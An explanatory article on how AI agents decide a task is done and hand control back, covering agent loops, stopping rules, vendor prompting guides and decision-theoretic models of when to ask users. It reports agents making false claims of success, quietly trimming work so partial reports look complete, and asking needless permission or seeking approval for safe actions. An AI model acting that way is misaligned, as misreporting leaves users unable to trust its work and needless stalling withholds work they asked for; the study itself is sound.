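# How AI agents decide that a task is done and hand control back to the user

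## How an agent's run ends

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task for someone. With these tools, it can read and edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages. People give agents anything from a one-line correction in a program to jobs that run for hours. In every job, the agent must at some point stop acting and leave the next decision to the user. This return of control may come because the work is finished, the agent is blocked or it has a question. An agent that stops too soon leaves the job half done, while one that continues too long does unwanted work that the user has to pay for and may have to undo. The technology news site Techzine reported in June 2026 that Microsoft, which builds agents into its code editor Visual Studio Code, considers judging when a task is complete one of the hardest things an autonomous agent has to do.

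### The agent loop

Around the model sits ordinary software, the harness, which runs the model's tool calls, keeps the history and enforces limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two work together in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with instructions and a list of the available tools. The model answers with a request for a tool call or with a message for the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting a tool. The harness then shows the message and waits. Everything from the user's request to that moment is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. (Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" for a single round trip inside the loop; here the word always has OpenAI's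 wider sense.)

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small job through these steps. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The model calls a tool that runs the tests, and the output shows three failures. The model reads the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass. The model then writes one line telling the user that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass. The line contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The model could have kept the loop going by calling another tool, perhaps to run the rest of the project's tests or tidy neighbouring code.

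That last line is a completion claim, which is a statement by the agent, in words or in a status field, that the task is done. In the basic loop, the harness stops because of the message's form, regardless of its content. If the model had written the same line right after seeing the three failures, the loop would have ended the same way.

Most turns are short. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But the longest 0.1% of turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The longer an agent works alone, the more the outcome depends on its own judgement of when to stop.

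### Who or what ends the run

The simplest way for a run to end is for the model to send a message without a tool call, but this can easily happen by accident when the model comments on its progress and leaves out the next call. Some developers therefore give the agent a "done" tool and treat the task as finished only when the agent calls it. According to the *inspect_ai.agent* documentation from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the standard agent in the institute's evaluation software runs until the model calls a tool named submit. If the model sends a plain message instead, the software prompts it to continue. When the agent has no submit tool, the same message ends the run. A call to a "done" tool can also include a claim of success or failure that a program can read. In *CodeActionBench*, by Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot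 and ended each attempt with a call containing a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. The researchers could then compare the claim with a hidden check of where the objects had ended up.

An agent also returns control when it asks the user a question. In Codex, a question is a message without a tool call, so the loop handles it like a final answer. Claude Code can also ask through a separate tool, which returns the user's reply to the model as a tool result. Anthropic used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped itself in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access.

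A run can also end for reasons outside the model. Developers can cap the number of steps, the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), the time or the money. According to the *Loop Control* page from Vercel, a web development tools company, one of its standard agents stops after 20 steps by default and another has no such limit. Anthropic sets no limit by default. UK AISI's *Agent Basics* tells users of its basic agent to always set one, so that a model stuck in a loop eventually stops. A cap applies however much of the work is done. With a limit of two tool-using steps, the agent in Anthropic's example would have stopped after reading the files but before changing anything, and the program that started it would have received an error label and no closing message.

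The user can also interrupt the run. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Users also interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%). Finally, the harness may halt the run when something breaks, such as the connection to the model.

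A harness can also prevent a run from ending. The source code of one Hugging Face agent includes a guard for cases where the model writes a message without a tool call while its plan still has unfinished items. The guard sends the model a list of those items, with the instruction "Do not return control to the user yet" and a demand for at least one more tool call.

### Stopping and being finished

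Whether the task is done and what the agent does about it are separate facts. Crossing them gives the cases in the table.

| What the agent does | The task is done | The task is not done |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion | Correct completion | False success |
| Goes on working | Overrun | Ordinary work in progress |
| Reports failure | Mistaken report of failure | Honest failure |
| Asks the user | Needless question | Clarification question, or an early stop if the agent could have gone on without the answer |
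| Is cut off before it reports | Finished work that nobody has announced | Unfinished work without an explanation |

An early stop means the agent returns control while it could still do authorised work, and it can overlap with other cases. Suppose the coding agent repairs two of the three tests and could have repaired the third. It has stopped early even if it honestly tells the user that one test still fails. If it says that all three pass, it has also produced a false success, which is worse because the user now has no reason to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports false success rates from 13% to 89%, depending on the model, in its two benchmarks.

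Benchmarks that score only the final outcome miss most of these distinctions. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses and scored separately whether the task was done and whether the agent then closed with a correct report. In one example, an agent switches on a lamp as asked, doesn't notice that this completes the task, and keeps wandering about the house. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct closing report was also required, their scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often did the task and then reached its step limit without reporting. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the corresponding faults in agents that browse the web and write software, calling overrun "termination miss" and stopping before the work is complete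 "premature termination".

The table's more unusual combinations also occur. In the robot tasks of Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in four attempts but hit a limit before it could report. GPT-6 Astra once reported failure on a task it had completed.

### One more step

The basic rule for stopping is to take another step only while its expected benefit exceeds its cost. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) takes this rule from Russell and Wefald's 1991 work on how a machine should ration its computation. Each possible computation has a value, which is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of the computation, and the machine stops when no computation has a positive value. Software companies face the same choice before a release. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) weighs the cost of further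 testing, including business lost through delay, against the cost of shipping an unknown number of faults.

Suppose the coding agent has edited the file and could hand over the work. The work has a 0.2 probability of being wrong, and delivering wrong work means a loss of 20, in whatever unit the user cares about. The agent can run a check, which means a loss of 1. If there is a defect, the check finds it nine times in ten, and it never raises a false alarm. Fixing a defect once it is found adds no further loss.

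Delivering at once has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. The check would reduce that loss by nine tenths, or 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This is more than the loss of 1 from running the check, so the agent should run it.

If the check finds a defect, the agent fixes it and delivers. If the work passes, it may still be wrong, because the check misses one defect in ten. Before the check, the chance of a defect it would miss was 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the chance that the work was sound was 0.8. After a pass, the probability of a defect is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 0.024. A second check of the same quality is worth 0.9 × 0.024 × 20, or about 0.44, which is less than 1, so the agent should stop.

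With these costs, the agent should check again if the probability of error is above about 0.056 and deliver if it is below. Higher stakes justify somewhat more checking. If wrong work cost 200 instead of 20, the second check would be worth about 4.4 and the agent should run it, but a third would be worth only about 0.45. This assumes that each new check has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. Running the same three tests again on the same code would normally be worth nothing.

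Looking only one step ahead can also mislead an agent. Suppose the check needs a test environment, and that setting up the environment and running the check each subtract 1 from the value of the run. Setting up the environment finds no defects, so an agent that values each step separately skips it and delivers the work. Yet the two steps together subtract only 2 and add 3.6. According to Callaway and colleagues, the one-step version of the rule is optimal when each further step brings less improvement than the one before; otherwise, it stops too soon. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, add that real planning programs rarely improve so smoothly. A long stretch without progress may come just before a large gain.

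### Where the numbers come from

In the example, the agent was given the probability of error, but a real agent has to estimate it. Suppose it estimates a 0.05 chance that its work is wrong when the true figure is 0.2. The first check then appears to be worth only 0.9, so the agent follows the rule and skips it. This leaves the user with an expected cost of 4, when checking would have reduced the total to 1.4. Budd and colleagues point out that earlier methods for deciding when to stop planning often assumed that the quality of the current solution is known exactly. That assumption is reasonable when quality means the length of a route, but much less so when the solution is a repaired program.

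Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that language models have more trouble estimating probabilities than using them to decide whether to keep checking. They gave models a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The model can open a box, which shrinks the prize, or commit to a guess. When told the probabilities, even the small model Qwen3-8B could follow the best strategy. But when models had to estimate their own confidence on questions about obscure facts, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical correction cut the gap to 0.029, but fitting it required questions with known answers.

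To apply the rule, the agent also has to estimate the burden of interrupting the user and understand what the user means by "done". A user who asks for three failing tests to be fixed may want only those tests to pass, or may want the underlying fault removed throughout the program. Suppose that half of the original 0.2 chance of error is the risk that the agent has misread the request, and that the check can find only faults in the code. After one passed check, a second is worth about 0.2, while a question that settles what the user meant is worth about 2.2, because a misreading is now by far the most likely reason for the work to be wrong. Whether to ask then depends on how disruptive the question would be, and the agent usually has to guess whether the user is at the screen. A user who is there may be able to answer with almost no effort, but if the user left the job running overnight,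 a question can mean eight idle hours.

### Four views

People who design and study agents disagree about which of these quantities an agent can be trusted to judge, and about which mistakes are worst. One view is that the agent should keep working until everything in the task is finished, because users delegate to avoid being called back. A second is that it should consult the user whenever the answer is worth the interruption. A third is that it should do only what the user asked for and what the request plainly implies, then let the user decide on any further work. A fourth is that a completion check, meaning a test, a program or a second model, should decide instead of the working agent. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), for instance, the agent submits a certificate of completion, and a separate program checks it against the terms of the task and a record of the evidence.

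Developers often combine several ways of ending an agent's run. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* guide describes two settings in Visual Studio Code that let the agent use its tools without asking for approval. Under "Bypass approvals", the agent still stops and waits when a question blocks its progress, while under "Autopilot" it answers such questions itself and keeps working until it decides the task is complete. Anthropic lets developers combine, in a single agent, a tool for asking the user questions, limits on steps and spending, and their own code that inspects the result when the agent tries to finish.

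## The case for working until the whole task is finished

People give an agent a job so that they can do something else. If it comes back with the job half done, they have to read what it did, work out what is missing and tell it to continue. Those who want an agent to work until everything is finished therefore treat stopping early as the main error to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic make this case in their prompting guides for developers, which suggest wording for an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request from a user. The guides contain few measurements, but they describe faults that the companies have seen in their own models, including several ways of stopping too soon.

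### How agents stop too soon

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that, deep into a long session, the model occasionally ends its turn by announcing a step ("I'll now run X") without making the tool call. The harness then hands back control just as it would if the agent had finished. A user who is present types "continue" and loses a few seconds. If the agent starts at 6 p.m. and stops this way at 6:20, a user who returns at 9 the next morning has lost more than fourteen hours.

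A model may also ask permission to do what the user has already told it to do. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* gives the example "Shall I apply this?" If a user asks an agent to fix three failing tests, and the agent finds the fault, works out a fix and then asks whether to make it, the user will almost certainly say yes, because they have already asked for the fix. The agent learns almost nothing by asking, but the question delays an unattended run for as long as an important one would. Anthropic accepts the pattern in pair programming, where the user follows along, but advises developers to discourage it in long unattended jobs.

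Some models stop because the session has become long. A long run fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*, from 2025, warned that Claude might start to wrap up its work as it neared the limit. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 still occasionally suggested a new session, offered to summarise and hand off, or trimmed its own work, most often when the harness showed it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or, failing that, to tell the model that it has ample room. The job can continue past the limit if the harness replaces older text with a summary. If the model instead offers to hand off overnight, the job sits idle until morning. Trimming can do more harm, because a report on 25 of 40 files may look complete to a user who doesn't count them.

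The software around the model can also cause early stops. Starting with GPT-5.4, developers can label each of the model's messages as a progress note or a final answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* warns that if the harness drops the label, a workflow may treat a progress note as the final answer. Telling the model to persist would not fix this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers moving to that coding model to delete any instruction to announce a plan at the start, because it can make the model stop abruptly.

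### OpenAI's advice from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6

In *Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI recommended three reminders for the prompt of every agent built on the model, which was released in 2025. One told the model to keep going until the user's query was "completely resolved" and to end its turn only when sure that the problem was solved. Another told it to look things up with its tools instead of guessing. The third, which was optional, told it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. OpenAI reported that the three together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, by "close to 20%", and turned the model from something like a chatbot into a much more "eager" agent.

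It is unknown how much of this gain came from persistence, because OpenAI gave a separate figure only for explicit planning, which raised the pass rate by 4%. OpenAI also didn't specify whether the "20%" gain was in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the tasks. If that was the score with the reminders, the score without them was about 35% if the gain was in percentage points, or 46% if it was relative. The benchmark's design also favours persistence, because no user is there to answer questions and an agent that stops to ask one fails the task.

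In a sample response from the same guide, a single tool call keeps the model from stopping early. The bug report given to the model is essentially just "Typerror". The model replies that this is too vague to start debugging, lists what it needs to know, says it will look through the project's files, and makes the call that lists them in the same response. Without that call, the turn would have ended and the user would have received only a complaint about the bug report. To prevent this, OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model that when it says it will make a tool call, it must actually make it.

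The advice became more forceful with GPT-5 in August 2025. For developers who wanted fewer clarifying questions, OpenAI's *GPT 5 prompting guide* included a prompt with the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent was to find or deduce the most reasonable approach instead. In a companion sheet, *GPT-5 for Coding*, OpenAI added that the agent need not ask the human to confirm an assumption, "as you can always adjust later", and should act on the most reasonable one and record it for the user. But OpenAI also recommended that developers separate safe actions from risky ones, according to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT 5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, so that an agent handling a payment would hand back control sooner than one running a search.

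GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes ended long tasks before reaching a complete solution. To counter this, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommended instructions that included the line "Be extremely biased for action". If a directive was somewhat ambiguous, the model should assume that the user wanted the change made. If the user asked "should we do x?" and the model's answer was yes, it should also do x, because leaving the user to follow up with "please do it" was "very bad". Yet an example elsewhere in the guide, for an agent that books restaurant tables, told the model not to guess a name or a time and to ask for whichever was missing. A coding agent can often work out a missing detail from the project, but a booking agent has to ask the customer what time they want to eat.

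OpenAI also used some of this wording in its own coding agent, Codex. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (nilenso, 2026) quotes a section of the Codex system prompt called "Autonomy and Persistence", which shares a long sentence with the GPT-5.1 guide. In that sentence, OpenAI tells the model to carry changes through to a verified result unless the user explicitly pauses or redirects it. In the prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to stop, summarise and ask any necessary questions if the agent keeps rereading or re-editing the same files without clear progress.

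By mid-2026 OpenAI was discouraging developers from using blanket commands. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. For matters of judgement, including when to ask and when to keep iterating, it recommends decision rules and explicit stopping conditions. One sample instruction tells the model to check after every tool result whether it can answer the user's core request with useful evidence, and to answer if it can. Another tells it to ask a question only if the missing detail could substantially change the answer or if guessing would be risky.

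This was partly a response to agents doing more than they needed to. OpenAI had already warned in its GPT-5 coding sheet that firm demands for thoroughness could backfire, because the model might overdo what it would have done anyway. An agent told only to keep going also has no instruction about when to stop, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that when a task has weak stopping criteria, letting the model reason for longer can lead to overthinking, needless searching or worse output.

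Developers could also overcorrect towards caution. In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI reports that repeating instructions like "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model seek approval for safe and expected actions. It suggests stating once what each kind of request authorises: local changes and harmless tests for a request to build or fix something, and only a report for a request to explain, review or plan. Under this policy, an agent asked "should we do x?" would answer without doing x, which is the opposite of the instruction for GPT-5.1.

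### The instructions for GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.1

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists four reasons for an agent to stop and consult the user: the scope of the task has changed significantly, something concrete blocks the work, the user needs to resolve a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. In all other cases, the agent should continue. If it is about to end with a plan, a suggested next step or a request for a routine decision, it should do that work itself, provided it has authorisation. Where a detail is unclear, it should make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Before finishing, it should check that the result covers every part of the request.

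OpenAI provides this wording because its GPT-6.2 Astra model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The wording discourages that pause, so it can be the wrong instruction when pausing is justified.

Anthropic's counterpart for Claude Fable 5.1, under the heading "Finish the whole task", consists of two additions to the system prompt. The first tells the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions during the task, so asking "Shall I…?" will block the work. The model should take reversible steps that follow from the request without asking. Before ending its turn, it should check its last paragraph for a plan, a question or a promise, and do any such work immediately. It should end the turn only when the task is complete or it needs something only the user can provide. It should also stop before destructive actions and before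 changes of scope that the user must decide.

The second addition covers partial results. If a question comes up midway, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. Then it can state an assumption and continue. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it should deliver the finished part and ask the question at the end of the same turn. Suppose one of the three failing tests needs a password that the agent doesn't have. The agent should fix the other two and report exactly why the third still fails. Anthropic doesn't allow the model to quietly reduce the job, because that is the user's decision. Under the same addition, the model shouldn't expand the job either.

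Anthropic gives no figures for how much the additions help, but it reports that the first alone produces most of the effect. Much of the effect comes from the sentence about the absent user, probably because the agent no longer has to guess whether anyone is there to answer.

### Why a guess can be better than a wait

The argument for persistence is easiest to see in an overnight run. Imagine an agent that has five hours of work left at 11 p.m. when it finds that part of the request is ambiguous, and the user won't be back until 8 a.m. If the agent asks and waits for an answer, it finishes at 1 p.m. If it continues with the more likely interpretation, it finishes at 4 a.m., and if that interpretation is right, the result is ready when the user returns.

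If the guess was wrong, the user corrects it at eight. At worst, the agent does all five hours again and finishes at one, as it would have done had it waited, plus the time needed to find and undo the mistake. Allow half an hour for that. The agent gains five hours by guessing right and loses half an hour by guessing wrong, so guessing saves time on average unless the probability of a wrong guess is above 10/11, or about 91%. (This leaves out the price of the wasted computation.)

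On this reasoning, an agent that stops to offer a choice between approaches could often have chosen one and reported the choice. Offering such a choice was the most common reason Claude Code stopped itself in Anthropic's sample. The reasoning also explains why both companies make an exception for acts that the agent cannot take back. A user can discard a night of edits to a copy of a program, and for GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests working in isolated copies and submitting draft changes, which keeps edits easy to discard. The agent cannot take back a sent email or a purchase, and OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.4 has the agent ask before either.

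But agents can misjudge what is reversible. An agent might change a price in a shared file, assuming it can undo the change later by restoring the file. If another program has sent customers invoices at the new price in the meantime, restoring the file won't recall those invoices.

### Assumptions that spread

Longer runs involve more guesses. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the gap between what the user wrote and what the work turns out to involve. Whenever Claude reaches something in that gap, it has to make its best guess at what the user wants. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, an agent that makes ten guesses will get them all right only about 35% of the time.

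Later work also builds on earlier guesses. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a shop's customer accounts to a new database overnight, and the agent assumes that customers can be given new account numbers. It converts the records, updates a dozen files that refer to the numbers and rewrites the tests to expect them. The tests all pass, but they rely on the same assumption, so they cannot show that it was wrong. If the user notices in the morning, only the night's work is lost, and the user can start again with a clearer instruction. If nobody notices, the shop may adopt the new numbers and find weeks later that old invoices no longer match its customers.

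A user can correct a stated assumption later only if they see it and understand what follows from it. But according to Anthropic, the final message from Claude Fable 5.1 may cover only the last step of a long job. OpenAI tells GPT-6.2 to make its final answer self-contained because the interface collapses earlier progress notes once that answer appears. An assumption stated only in one of those notes is easy to miss. Even a complete list of assumptions may not help much if the one about the account numbers is seventh of ten and the agent describes it as a detail of the conversion.

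A model might instead catch its own bad assumption. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Claude Fable 5 checks its work against the original intent at each step and corrects a bad early assumption without being told. Previously, a member of Rakuten's team had to make such corrections himself. If models reliably caught their own bad assumptions, the case for letting them run would be much stronger. But the story is marketing material about a single customer, and it includes no count of the bad assumptions the model missed. Rereading the request also helps only if the request contains the answer. If it never mentioned account numbers, the agent can't learn what the user wants by rereading it.

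### Questions the agent no longer asks

Anthropic warns that its first addition can make Claude Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and tells developers to check this trade-off on their own tasks. The effect probably arises because the text gives the model a reason not to ask any question, namely that nobody will answer. That reason applies as much to a question about whether customers may receive new account numbers as it does to "Shall I apply this?" The second addition is meant to preserve the useful questions by telling the model to consult the user when different readings of a request would lead to materially different work. But the model can follow this instruction only if it notices that there is a second reading. An agent that sees only one doesn't know it is making an assumption, so it can't state that assumption to the user.

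How much time an agent loses by stopping to ask a question depends heavily on whether the user is there. If the same five hours of work remain but the user is at the desk and can answer in one minute, a wrong guess discovered only at the end wastes five and a half hours, including the half hour to undo it. Asking is then worthwhile once the chance of a wrong guess exceeds about 0.3%, whereas in the overnight run the agent should have guessed even at 90%. If people also use the agent interactively, a developer who leaves "the user is not watching" in its system prompt gives it the wrong threshold for those sessions.

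OpenAI optimised the sample prompt in its GPT-5.3-Codex guide on internal evaluations, for bias towards action among other things. It advises developers who run their own evaluations to give the model even more autonomy, but concedes that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". Success on tests without a user is therefore weak evidence that an agent should behave the same way when someone is available to answer.

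Developers can get agents to ask some of the questions they would otherwise skip. Anthropic lets developers add a sentence that lists the confirmations their product needs, and OpenAI advises telling GPT-5.6 which ambiguities should trigger a question. Some tools also let an agent ask a question and continue with whatever does not depend on the answer. For the hardest tasks, Anthropic recommends having Claude Fable 5 work out the scope and ask its clarifying questions before it begins, when the user is usually still present and no work has been built on a guess. However, questions asked at the start cannot cover a gap that the agent discovers only hours into the job.

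## The case for consulting the user when the answer is worth the interruption

An agent that discovers a gap in its instructions hours into a job has to guess or ask. Those who favour consulting the user want it to ask when the information is worth the user's attention and the possible delay to the work. They think the agent should weigh each question separately rather than follow a blanket instruction never to stop or always to ask first, because the same question may be worth asking in the afternoon but not in the middle of the night.

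### What an answer is worth

The reasoning comes from decision theory, where Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a standard source. The value of information is how much better the decision-maker expects to do with it than without it. An answer that could not change what the agent does is therefore worth nothing, so "Shall I apply this?" is a poor question when the user has already asked for the fix.

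Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer accounts to a new database overnight. It can keep the old account numbers, which takes extra work, or issue new ones. Keeping the old numbers is worth 8 whatever the user wants. New numbers are worth 10 if the user accepts them and −40 if not, because old invoices will no longer match. The agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the user will accept new numbers. Issuing them without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average, so an agent that can't ask should keep the old ones and get 8. An agent that asks first gets 10 nine times in ten and 8 otherwise, or 9.8 on average, so the user's answer is worth 9.8 − 8 = 1.8.

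The value of an answer depends on the stakes as well as on the agent's uncertainty. If the shop could easily repair the mismatched invoices, unwanted new numbers might still be worth 6. Issuing new numbers without asking would then be worth 9.6, and the answer would add only 0.2, even though the agent is as unsure as before.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that could act on its own or ask first. Horvitz's test system at Microsoft, LookOut, analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. It could do nothing, ask, or draft the appointment. Each option had one score if the user wanted the help and another if not, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected score.

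Suppose drafting the appointment scores 1 if the user wants the draft and 0 if not. Doing nothing scores 0.2 if the user wants the draft and 1 if not. Asking scores 0.8 and 0.7 in the same two cases, since a question is a small nuisance either way. If p is the probability that the user wants the draft, the expected scores are p for drafting, 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing and 0.7 + 0.1p for asking. The software should do nothing when p is below about 0.33, ask when p is between about 0.33 and 0.78, and draft the appointment when p is higher.

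These two thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is absorbed in something else and the score of a needless question drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.67. In some cases where the software would have asked, it now acts, and in others it does nothing. But Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting.

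LookOut also timed its offers of help. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before opening the calendar, so the software waited longer before offering help with them. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want the help, then apologised and disappeared. The user lost little, because they could still open the calendar themselves. An agent halfway through a task can't withdraw its question so easily, because someone still has to make the decision.

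### When the user is slow to answer

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the difficulty of deciding when to consult the user in Electric Elves, a system that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its daily business. Each researcher had a software assistant called Friday, which decided, for example, whether to tell colleagues that its user would miss a meeting. An early version learned from examples when to leave a decision to the user, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. In one case, colleagues sat in the meeting room while a Friday waited for a reply that never came. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five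 minutes each time.

The researchers concluded that the agent should plan the whole sequence in advance, including what to do if nobody answers. They write "H(5)A" for a plan that gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the agent decide. The agent values a decision by its quality minus the harm done by waiting for it, averaged over the times when the user might reply. Delaying the deadline can also help, for instance by moving the meeting back 15 minutes. In the case they worked out, this helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

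Users of Electric Elves took five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether they would give a talk. Suppose the user's decision is worth 20 points more than the agent's, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1 point. Waiting for an answer from the office computer subtracts 5 points, so the agent should ask. Waiting for one from the handheld device would subtract 60, so the agent should decide for itself.

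An agent that has handed a decision to the user should take it back once the expected harm from further delay outweighs the benefit of the user's judgement. If the user is equally likely to reply in each coming minute, and each minute of delay does the same harm, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting however long it has already waited. A time limit makes sense when delay becomes more harmful, for example once people have gathered in the meeting room, or when a reply becomes less likely because the user has gone home.

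### The rule and a test of it

Put together, these ideas give a rule. An agent should ask when

value of the answer > cost of interruption + cost of delay + cost of lost trust

The interruption takes the user's time and breaks their concentration. Delay does harm only while the agent has nothing else useful to do. Trust matters because a user who has answered five trivial questions may skim the sixth. In the example of the account numbers, suppose the harm is 0.5 from the interruption, 0.2 from lost trust and 0.3 from each idle hour. If the user answers within a few minutes, the total harm is little more than 0.7 and the answer is worth 1.8, so the agent should ask. If the agent would sit idle for eight hours, the total harm is 3.1, and it should keep the old numbers.

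Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents that ran on two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For every candidate question, the language model predicts how the user would answer in each case and how the answer would change those probabilities. The agent uses these predictions to compute the question's value, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it; otherwise it acts. The researchers tested this on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and buying a product from a vague request.

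A common alternative is to ask until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, which ignores the stakes. When correctly identifying an animal was worth 1, a correct diagnosis was worth 10 and each question carried a penalty of 0.05, the agent that calculated values kept questioning the patient for several rounds after the threshold rule had stopped. In 18 of 20 combinations of tasks, models and penalties, the agent did at least as well as the best-tuned alternative.

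The agent did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. On the animals and diseases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that accurately estimated the value of its questions would not expect to lose by asking, so this one probably overvalued them.

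### Searching, asking and working in the meantime

Often an agent can also look for the missing fact itself. Wang, Liu and Wang work out when it should in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026). In their main example, an agent has to choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver within a maximum lead time, but the manager who delegated the purchase hasn't stated the limit. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders. Meanwhile, the agent can extract prices and calculate costs without knowing it.

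Time passes in periods. In each period the agent can make one search or complete one unit of independent work, meaning work that doesn't need the missing fact. Its state consists of three things:

- x, the units of independent work left;
- k, the number of searches that have failed;
- z, the status of the missing fact: unresolved with no question sent, unresolved with a question pending, or resolved.

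The manager is available in each period with probability a and can then answer one question. While a question is pending, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds. The task is complete when no work is left and the fact is resolved.

The agent tries to minimize the expected total of four costs: w for each period until completion, c for each search, κ for each question sent, because the notification interrupts the manager, and η for each answer, because it takes the manager's time. A withdrawn question therefore incurs κ but not η.

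Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records at all, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it fails, the chance that the records contain the limit drops from 0.6 to about 0.43. The second search finds the limit half the time if it is there, so it succeeds with probability of about 0.21. The next search's chance of success is about 0.14 after two failures and about 0.02 after five.

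### When to stop searching

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent needs just two thresholds once it has finished its independent work and can only search or wait for the manager. Both are numbers of failed searches. One determines when the agent should ask if it hasn't already, and the other determines when it should stop searching while a question is pending.

If a question is pending and the manager is away, a successful search saves the cost of an answer, η, and the cost of waiting for the manager, which is w/a because the wait lasts 1/a periods on average. The agent should therefore search as long as

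q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Suppose w and η are 1, the manager is available half the time, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. A success then saves 1 + 2 = 3, so the first search is worth 0.30 × 3 = 0.9, far more than the penalty. Another search is worth about 0.13 after four failures but about 0.07 after five, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops searching.

Before the agent has asked, a successful search also saves the cost of sending the question, κ. The number of searches the agent should make before asking depends heavily on κ. It should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8 and after six if κ is 60. An agent that asks at once can still continue the search whenever the manager is away. When κ is 60, the agent makes a sixth search that it would not have made with a question already pending, because success could still spare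 the manager a very costly interruption.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that having plenty of other work can give an agent more reason to ask, even though it can keep busy. Suppose a single search settles whether the limit is in the records, with a 0.5 chance of finding it. Suppose also that w, κ and η all equal 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The expected total costs are then as follows.

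| Independent work left | Search first, ask if it fails | Ask first, search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

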